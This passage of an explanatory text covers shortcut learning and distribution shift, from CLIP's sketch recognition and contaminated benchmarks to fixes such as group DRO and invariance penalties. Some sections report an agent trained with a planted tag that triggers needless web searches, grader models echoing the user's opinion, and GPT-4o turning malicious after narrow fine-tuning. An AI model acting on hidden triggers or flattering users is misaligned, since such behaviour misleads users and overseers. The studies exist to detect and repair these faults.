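The results of the two experiments are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Removing the closest sketches from the training data lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and removing nearly all drawings lowered it by over 20 in a different but similar set-up. CLIP therefore needs to have seen sketches, but not a sketch of the same dog, and probably not even many sketches of dogs. It seems to combine what it has learned about drawings with what it has learned about dogs. This allows it to handle new cases, but it is a narrower ability than recognising a dog in any style. Photographs did help somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy.

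*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to artificial changes such as computer-made distortions, and suggested that overlap with its training data might explain part of its success on natural changes. Miller and colleagues found that training first on ImageNet changed the line relating accuracy on familiar and new data for wildlife camera models, but not for satellite image models. They suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with a wildlife camera in a new position, but not with satellites, which always look straight down.

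### Test questions that models have already seen

Training data collected from across the web may include the benchmark used to test the model. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for software repair, consists of 500 real problems from public code. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

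That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that repaired every program correctly could still lose up to 16 points, while one that had memorized the original repair might pass a faulty test by reproducing the incidental details it requires. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memorization. The faulty tests are errors in the labels, so a larger model would not correct them.

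One remedy is to have a program write new questions for every test. CLADDER, a benchmark from 2023, does this for reasoning about cause and effect. Each question describes how variables influence one another, gives a few probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. Answering should require the theory of causation, because patients who take a drug may differ from those who don't.

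Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and found that much simpler methods work. In one common type, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. A random forest, which is a collection of small decision trees, had no means of reading the causal story but still got 86.8% of all the questions right from features such as the question's length, certain words and three of its numbers.

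They then fine-tuned four open language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models started between 52% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. After 2,000 example questions, all of them exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. Models of very different sizes improved at about the same rate, which would be odd if they were learning a difficult kind of reasoning. To see what carried over, the researchers used CounterBench, a similar test by other people:

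| Model | CLADDER | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on surface features | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, as released | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, fine-tuned on CLADDER | over 80% | 71.5% |

The last CounterBench figure is for 4,000 training questions. The model had passed 80% on CLADDER with 2,000. Fine-tuning taught OLMo something that also works on another test. The random forest carries over even better, so the two tests probably share some surface patterns, which makes OLMo's result weaker evidence of a general skill than it would otherwise be.

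Commercial models are harder to judge. Clarke and colleagues tested five leading models after removing information that a causal calculation needs. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when they deleted the background conditions and the description of what influences what. It fell further when they deleted some or all of the probabilities, but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

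The researchers think these models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies on the web. That may be too strong, because some questions can be guessed from everyday knowledge of the variables, and the answers to one type of question don't depend on the numbers. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering raised its score from 76.3% to 91.7%, which suggests that it was calculating something. Scores collapsed on CounterBench, but the models had to answer in one word, which may have hurt them. These results do mean that a high CLADDER score can't establish causal reasoning. Fresh questions prevent a model from recalling an answer, but they come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they have the limits of any held-out set.

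### A tag that triggers a web search

Language models increasingly act as agents, using tools such as a search engine while they work. A shortcut can then change how a model reaches an answer, even when the answer is still correct. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, where searching the web helps, and 500 maths problems, where running a short program helps. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries various answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index.

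The researchers then put the tag in front of maths problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the trained model searched the web in 0.9% of cases without the tag and 40.1% with it. Its accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so someone checking only the answers would hardly have noticed. Testing on held-out questions would not have revealed this behaviour either, because none of the maths problems among them carry the tag.

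A similar trick, adding code-like tags to the maths problems, caused little needless use of the programming tool. Yang and colleagues noticed that the model had improved a lot on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the maths. They suggest that an agent forms such a habit only with a tool it has learned to use well. If so, more capable agents might be more prone to it. The evidence is thin because they used one small model, two tools and a single run for each condition. Code-like tags also had little effect on the factual questions, so a tag's apparent meaning matters too.

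Penalizing tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary reduced needless searches to 0.2%. The habit also depended on the mix of examples in the data. When the cue was instead an instruction about how to format the answer, the habit was strong if all the examples with that cue were factual questions, still clear if 80% were, and almost gone if 70% were.

### People who ask a model about their symptoms

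Even a model that has learned the right rule can receive unfamiliar inputs once people use it. In 2025, Bean, Payne and colleagues reported a trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios and had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

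| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than those without one. They often left out important details and didn't always pick up the model's correct suggestions. Performance on standard medical exam questions did not predict these failures, nor did conversations in which another language model played the patient.

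All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions. But more medical knowledge could hardly have helped people name the condition, since the models alone were already right in about 95% of cases. The difficulty lay in the exchange between model and user, which tests on complete written scenarios don't measure. To improve that exchange, developers would need data on how worried people without medical training describe their symptoms and what they do with the reply.

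### Which gaps more data can fill

Scale mainly changes which cases are unfamiliar to the model. If one in a million pictures on the web is of a certain kind, about one would appear in a sample the size of ImageNet's training set and about 400 in a sample the size of CLIP's. If a user's drawings resemble some of CLIP's 400 million training images, it may not matter to that user whether the model recognises drawings in general or has simply seen many of them.

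Covering every combination of features takes far more data than covering each feature separately. If pictures differ in 30 independent yes-or-no ways, such as indoors or outdoors and drawn or photographed, there are more than a billion combinations, and 400 million pictures can't include them all. The model has to build the missing combinations from features it has seen. The experiments with drawings suggest that current models can do this to some extent, if each feature appears in the training data.

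Adding examples doesn't make a label a better measure of what the builders want. The health-cost algorithm showed the same bias in its manufacturer's much larger national data. More examples also don't determine which rule a model learns if every example fits both, such as searching because of the web-index tag or searching because the question calls for a fact. A larger model might learn the second rule, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. GPT-4o became malicious in general after narrow training on bad car advice. In the experiment with the formatting cue, the habit almost disappeared when three in ten of the training questions with the cue were maths problems, with no increase in the total number of questions.

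## Finding out which rule was learned, and changing it

Yang and colleagues knew which cue caused their model's needless web searches because they had planted it. Developers usually don't know which shortcuts their data contain, so they have to find out which rule a model has learned before they can change it.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stress tests on subgroups, on shifted data and on matched inputs.

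A subgroup test splits the ordinary test set by some feature, such as skin type, and scores the model on each part. It needs no new data, and it would expose a classifier that mislabels every alley cat, provided somebody had recorded which cats were alley cats. But it can't test cases missing from the original collection. The location rule gets all the original star and moon pictures right, so splitting them by quarter or by size would not expose it. Small groups also give noisy results, and the skin images included only 109 of the darkest skin type tested.

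In a shifted test, builders measure a model's average score on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. They can alter ordinary test inputs, for example by pixelating them, or collect new ones with another camera. Such a test misses any shortcut that still works on the shifted data. Blurring the stars and moons doesn't move them, so a model that learned the location rule would pass, while one that learned the shape rule might do worse. An average can also hide losses on some cases that are offset by gains on others.

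A matched test compares a model's answers to inputs that differ in one respect. D'Amour and colleagues had 100 copies of BERT rate how similar two sentences are. They compared each copy's rating for the pair "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for the pair "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model that doesn't associate doctors with either sex should rate both pairs the same on average. They repeated this for many jobs and correlated the differences in rating with the share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, although all the copies agreed with human similarity ratings about equally well (0.87 to 0.90).

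A model can pass a matched test by ignoring its input, since a program that gives every pair of sentences the same rating shows no difference between the original and edited versions. The edit must also change only what the tester intended. A few pairs may not be typical. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between radiographs, one swap changed the prediction greatly and another hardly changed it.

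All these tests check only for differences that someone thought of. D'Amour and colleagues show mathematically how much this can miss. They analysed a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the second. Two copies with different random weights have practically the same error on ordinary data. Yet each copy has a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. That shift depends on the copy's random weights, so a test built around one copy's weakness could easily miss the next copy's. The researchers chose these shifts to increase the error as much as possible, and ordinary use would rarely produce one.

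### New sites and silent trials

Testing at a new site, which medical researchers call external validation, partly avoids this limit because a real hospital differs from the old one in many ways that nobody listed. It can still miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as the chest tubes in images of collapsed lungs. Results at one new site are also of little use for predicting performance at the next. The first Epic Sepsis Model, for example, had uneven results even within a single hospital network.

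External validation also takes more patients than people tend to expect. If a model catches about 80% of pneumonia cases, a hospital needs about 250 patients with pneumonia to measure that share to within five percentage points. Zech and colleagues' Indiana data had only 3,807 radiographs, about 1% of which showed pneumonia. At that rate, the hospital would need about 25,000 radiographs.

A hospital can go further and run the model on current patients while hiding its scores from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did with the second sepsis model. Such a silent trial can reveal problems that tests on stored records miss. For example, a blood result may be labelled with the time a nurse took the sample, even though it reached the record three hours later. A test on old records would let the model use the result during those three hours, when it wouldn't yet be available in live use.

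A silent trial can't show what happens once doctors act on the scores. To learn that, the hospital needs a randomised trial like the one with the loan officers.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Language models can now help think up differences. *UNMASK* describes a four-step automated search for shortcuts in text classifiers.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. One might check whether a sentence contains "never".
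2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and do so again in another part.
3. The search then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier still gives the pattern's usual label too often, the pattern stays on the list.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a different language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the pattern's label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

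The researchers applied this to two classifiers trained on MultiNLI, one based on BERT and one on RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining. The search found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. The rewriting step confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The pattern neither relied on was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by about ten. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it.

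As a check, the researchers also ran the search on film reviews, where the label is whether the review is positive. It found patterns that predicted the label well, but removing them had almost no effect on the classifier in any of the 13 cases they could test. This is probably because each rewritten review had to keep its sentiment, so another negative word could have the same effect as the one removed. The method seems able to distinguish the effect of a suspicious word from the effect of its meaning.

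The search overlooks changes of topic or style because they are hard to express as short true-or-false programs. Rewriting a sentence to remove one pattern may also change something else, and the researchers often removed several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. Of 100 rewritten examples they checked, 94 still had the correct label. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the search found patterns that mention six of the eight demographic groups on the dataset's official list, but missed men and women.

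### Adding counterexamples

Once builders know about a shortcut, they can add examples in which it gives the wrong answer. In the mole archive, 60% of the melanomas and 10% of the harmless moles had ink beside them. Suppose the clinic copies every photograph, adding ink to the copy if the original had none and removing it if the original had some. Half the photographs in each class then have ink, so ink no longer predicts cancer.

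The ink rule was right 84% of the time on the old archive. On the enlarged one, no rule does better than calling all of these equally worrying moles harmless, which is right 80% of the time. Builders who don't know why the scores differ may conclude that the new data made the model worse.

The copies can also introduce a new shortcut. If the software leaves a faint smudge wherever it removes ink, 60% of the copied melanomas will have a smudge, compared with 10% of the copied harmless moles. Drawing ink on the skin of randomly chosen patients before photographing them would avoid this.

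People who train image models routinely crop the training images at random or change their colours, while keeping the labels the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, since a network can't rely on something that changes at random. It helps a model at a new site if the alterations happen to remove the correlations between features and labels that change there.

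### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, left the examples alone and changed what training minimises. They built the Waterbirds collection to test the idea, by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. It has 4,795 training pictures:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
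| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 95% of these right. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of E[ loss(f(X), Y) | group g ].

In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with a high loss.

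Changing the objective was not enough by itself. A large network can get every training picture right by memorising the 56 exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so the new objective has almost nothing left to improve, but the network still fails on new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder. These are the percentages of test pictures that their networks classified correctly:

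| Training | All pictures | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |

The penalty made ordinary training much worse, since the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and had no other reason to attend to them. With group DRO, the same penalty helped. (All these networks had already learned from ImageNet, which probably explains why ordinary training did better here than in Li and colleagues' comparison, where the networks started from scratch.)

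Group DRO requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and record the background of every training picture. It also protects only the groups people have named, and only while their contents stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smaller groups of Waterbirds, and most existing methods then did notably worse on the worst group. The worst-group accuracy of one existing method dropped by about 34.7%, although it had slightly outscored the paper's own method on the original pictures.

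### Rules that hold in several places

Builders may not know what the shortcut is but have data from several hospitals or cameras. They can then look for relations that hold in all of them. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation. It divides the model into a part φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that predicts the label from those features. With R_e for the average loss in place e, training looks for the φ and w that minimise

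R₁(w, φ) + R₂(w, φ) + …

on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every place separately.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated the idea with coloured digits. The label indicates whether a handwritten digit is below five, but they deliberately made it wrong for a quarter of the pictures, so a rule based on shape is right 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label for 90% of the pictures in one collection, 80% in another and 10% in a third. A model trained on the first two collections does best by following colour, which is right for 85% of their pictures, but it gets only 10% right in the third.

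The condition on w rules out colour. The best classifier based on colour is 90% confident in one training collection and 80% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. The best classifier based on shape is 75% confident in both. A model that satisfies the condition therefore has to use shape, and it gets 75% right in the third collection.

The condition is too hard to check exactly when the model is a neural network, so the practical version adds a penalty. The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each place would change as all of the model's scores were scaled up or down. If w is already the best classifier there, that rate is zero, and so is the penalty.

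The method works only if the shortcut agrees with the label more often in some training collections than in others. If colour had agreed with the label in 90% of cases in both collections, it would also have satisfied the condition.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Its last layer, a linear classifier that adds up the features from the earlier layers, may just give the background too much weight. In 2023 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed retraining only that layer, on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. With the earlier layers fixed, this is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes little computation.

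The two-feature example shows why balancing helps. The shortcut got its head start because it agreed with the label in 90% of cases. In a balanced set it agrees in 50%, so the first training step changes its weight by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, while the task feature's weight still grows.

People normally have to label the groups by hand. *UNMASK* instead formed them with the short programs from its search. On CivilComments, it measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight demographic groups, giving 16 groups in all. Retraining the last layer of BERT raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with groups labelled by hand. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

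The same repair failed on sentence pairs. BERT lost 3.4 points on MultiNLI and gained nothing useful on HANS, the test in which overlapping words mislead. Getting those pairs right requires tracking who did what to whom, and a new last layer can't supply that information if the earlier layers don't represent it clearly.

Retraining more of the network helped somewhat. In a method called product of experts, a simple model that is given only the known shortcuts predicts the label alongside the main model during training, so the main model gains little by learning those shortcuts. A version that also reweighted the examples raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, though the results varied by several points between three runs. RoBERTa scored 74.5% without any such correction.

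Product of experts did less well than last-layer retraining on the toxic comments. When it used groups from the automated search instead of a plain list of suspicious words, it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned demographic groups as toxic, but it missed more of the toxic comments aimed at those groups. Breaking a link between identity and toxicity can reduce one kind of error and increase another, so someone has to decide which matters more.

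### Averaging over edited inputs

Many people use language models that they can't retrain. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, propose a repair for them. Suppose a model grades solutions to maths problems and tends to agree with whatever the user says about them. The user can submit each solution several times, once with each possible opinion, and average the answers:

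f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) × M(x with the shortcut set to s).

M is the model's probability that the solution is correct, s runs over the possible opinions, and the weights w_s add up to 1.

Matton and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, this average is the best prediction that ignores the shortcut. They assume that the model's answers match the true probabilities in its training data, and that the edits change nothing but the shortcut. Write c for the content that matters, here the solution itself. By the law of total probability,

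P(Y = 1 | c) = Σ_s P(s | c) × P(Y = 1 | c, s).

The last factor is the model's output for the edited text, so the right weight for each opinion s is P(s | c), the share of training texts with content c that contain that opinion.

These shares belong to the training data, which the user doesn't have. Matton and colleagues state that a user generally can't work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test data. An invented case shows how this can happen. A model gives a solution a 90% chance of being correct if the user approves of it and 50% if the user disapproves. Two different training collections could have produced these answers:

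| Correct solutions with approval | Incorrect solutions with approval | Right weight for the "approve" answer | Best estimate that ignores the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 64% |

If opinions in the test data are unrelated to correctness, the unlabelled test texts can also look identical in the two cases. The user then can't tell from those texts and the model's answers whether the figure is 83% or 64%.

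One way around the problem is to use equal weights, which gives 70% here. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights put the solutions in the same order as the best weights would, so the AUC is the same, although the probabilities will usually be inaccurate. The other way is to measure the probability the model assigns to each edited text. A model that learned to predict whole texts, and not just the labels, should assign approval a higher probability beside this solution in the first case than in the second. This works only if the model's text probabilities are accurate, and the paper includes checks to detect some of the cases where they are not.

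The researchers tested this on six open language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on solutions in which the user called 95% of the incorrect ones incorrect, but only 5% of the correct ones. When they tested the models with this pattern reversed, the AUC was 0.06, meaning the models ranked the solutions almost exactly backwards. Averaging with equal weights raised the AUC to 0.70, and using weights from the text probabilities raised it to 0.75.

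Averaging does not teach a model maths. Without fine-tuning, the models also followed the user's opinion, and averaging raised their AUC on the reversed test from 0.11 to only 0.61. Averaging also lowers accuracy where the shortcut still works. When opinions matched correctness as they had in training, the fine-tuned models scored 0.96 without averaging and 0.70 with it. When the researchers fine-tuned on the labels alone, models scored 0.68 on the reversed test with averaging, while models trained on balanced data scored 0.79. Like group DRO, averaging also requires knowing about the shortcut in advance.

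### Comparisons with ordinary training

Researchers usually test a new training method on data that suit it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead compared eight special methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. They used seven collections of pictures, each from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or wildlife cameras in different places. They trained each network on all but one of a collection's sources and tested it on the remaining one. They gave every method the same kind of network and 20 random choices of settings, and repeated the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 networks.

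No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever of three ways the researchers used to choose settings. The table gives accuracy on the unseen source for two of these. One used the held-out score on the training sources, and the other used labelled examples from the unseen source, which builders would not normally have.

| Method | Seven collections, held-out score | Seven collections, new labels | Coloured digits, held-out score | Coloured digits, new labels |
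|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Best special method in each column | 67.2 | 69.4 | 52.0 | 70.2 |

The coloured digits help to explain the result. Invariant risk minimisation could produce a model that was right 70.2% of the time, close to the 75% possible from shape. But models that follow colour score higher on held-out data from the training sources, so choosing settings by that score meant rejecting the better model. A method for avoiding shortcuts therefore needs a way to choose its settings that doesn't reward shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete.

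Over the other six collections, invariant risk minimisation scored almost two points lower on average than ordinary training, even with labels from the new source.

Defenders of the special methods can point out that most of these collections change how the pictures look but don't reverse the relation between a feature and the label. Group DRO also had to treat each source as a group. On Waterbirds its groups were combinations of bird and background, which isolate the shortcut, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well it works with groups of that kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim to have refuted earlier work. They strengthened ordinary training with a larger network, careful tuning and altered copies of the pictures, and they allow that some rival methods might improve with the same changes. They also question whether such tests are realistic, since someone who wants to classify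 cartoons could label a few.

Later comparisons have mostly reached the same conclusion. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the special methods still don't consistently beat ordinary training when researchers choose settings fairly. Methods that combine several models do much better. One of these, SWAD, averages a network's weights from different points in training.

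Vuong and colleagues blame the theory behind the special methods, which typically assumes many varied sources or some knowledge of the new one. With only a few sources, a feature may look invariant by chance. A network trained to make its features alike across sources may also discard information it would need for a new one. They argue that combining models helps keep this information. This is consistent with the ResNet-50 experiments, where averaging the copies improved the stress-test results.

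### Causes and other useful features

Many of these methods draw on the idea that if certain factors cause the outcome in the same way everywhere, the probability of the outcome given those factors should also be the same everywhere. Other features may only be correlated with the outcome, and that correlation may disappear in a new setting. *Causal Regularization* (2019) mentions a growing belief that models need to be causal to work across domains.

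Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this belief in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about subjects such as health, employment and education. Each task had several domains. They trained some models on only the features that influence the outcome and others on all the features. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. Using only the causal features also did not reduce the accuracy lost between domains.

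A feature can improve predictions in a new place even if it doesn't cause the outcome. Suppose a clinic predicts flu from vaccination and recent contacts, which affect who catches it, and from fever, which flu causes. A model that uses only vaccination and contacts might be 65% accurate at every clinic. A model that also uses fever might be 90% accurate at the first clinic and 80% accurate at another where other illnesses often cause fever. The second model loses ten points at the new clinic but is still 15 points more accurate there than the first.

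One reply is that the theory is about the worst case, where causal features are the safe choice because the other features' relations to the label may change without limit. Colour's agreement with the label, for example, falls from 90% to 10%. The relations in Nastl and Hardt's tabular datasets may have changed much less. Salaudeen and colleagues made a similar complaint about image benchmarks.

Another reply is that tables of this kind record only some of the causes. Suppose income depends on education and local wages, but the table lists only education. Then the probability of a high income given education differs between regions, even though the table contains no misleading feature. The guarantee of stability applies to the full set of causes, which people rarely have.

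Both replies limit what can be concluded about the theory from the result, but they don't help someone who has to choose features from such a table. If the changes are likely to be moderate, there is little reason to drop a useful feature just because it isn't a cause. Ink beside a mole is different, because it would be useless as a feature in a clinic that marks every mole.

### Representative data as a legal duty

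Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the training, validation and testing data for systems classed as high-risk to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom developers intend the system to be used. As far as the system's purpose requires, the data must reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its use.

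This comes close to making the same-conditions premise a duty. A developer who trained a sepsis model on patients from three health care organisations would have to consider whether those patients resemble the ones at the hospitals that will buy it. Article 10 also covers labels, because developers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who used health costs as a proxy for health needs would have to document that assumption. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights.

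Article 10 covers shortcuts less fully. Even a perfectly representative sample of one clinic's moles would include the ink, and a network could learn to rely on it. The developer might find this while looking for biases, but the article doesn't require any particular stress test.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Developers now have until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.
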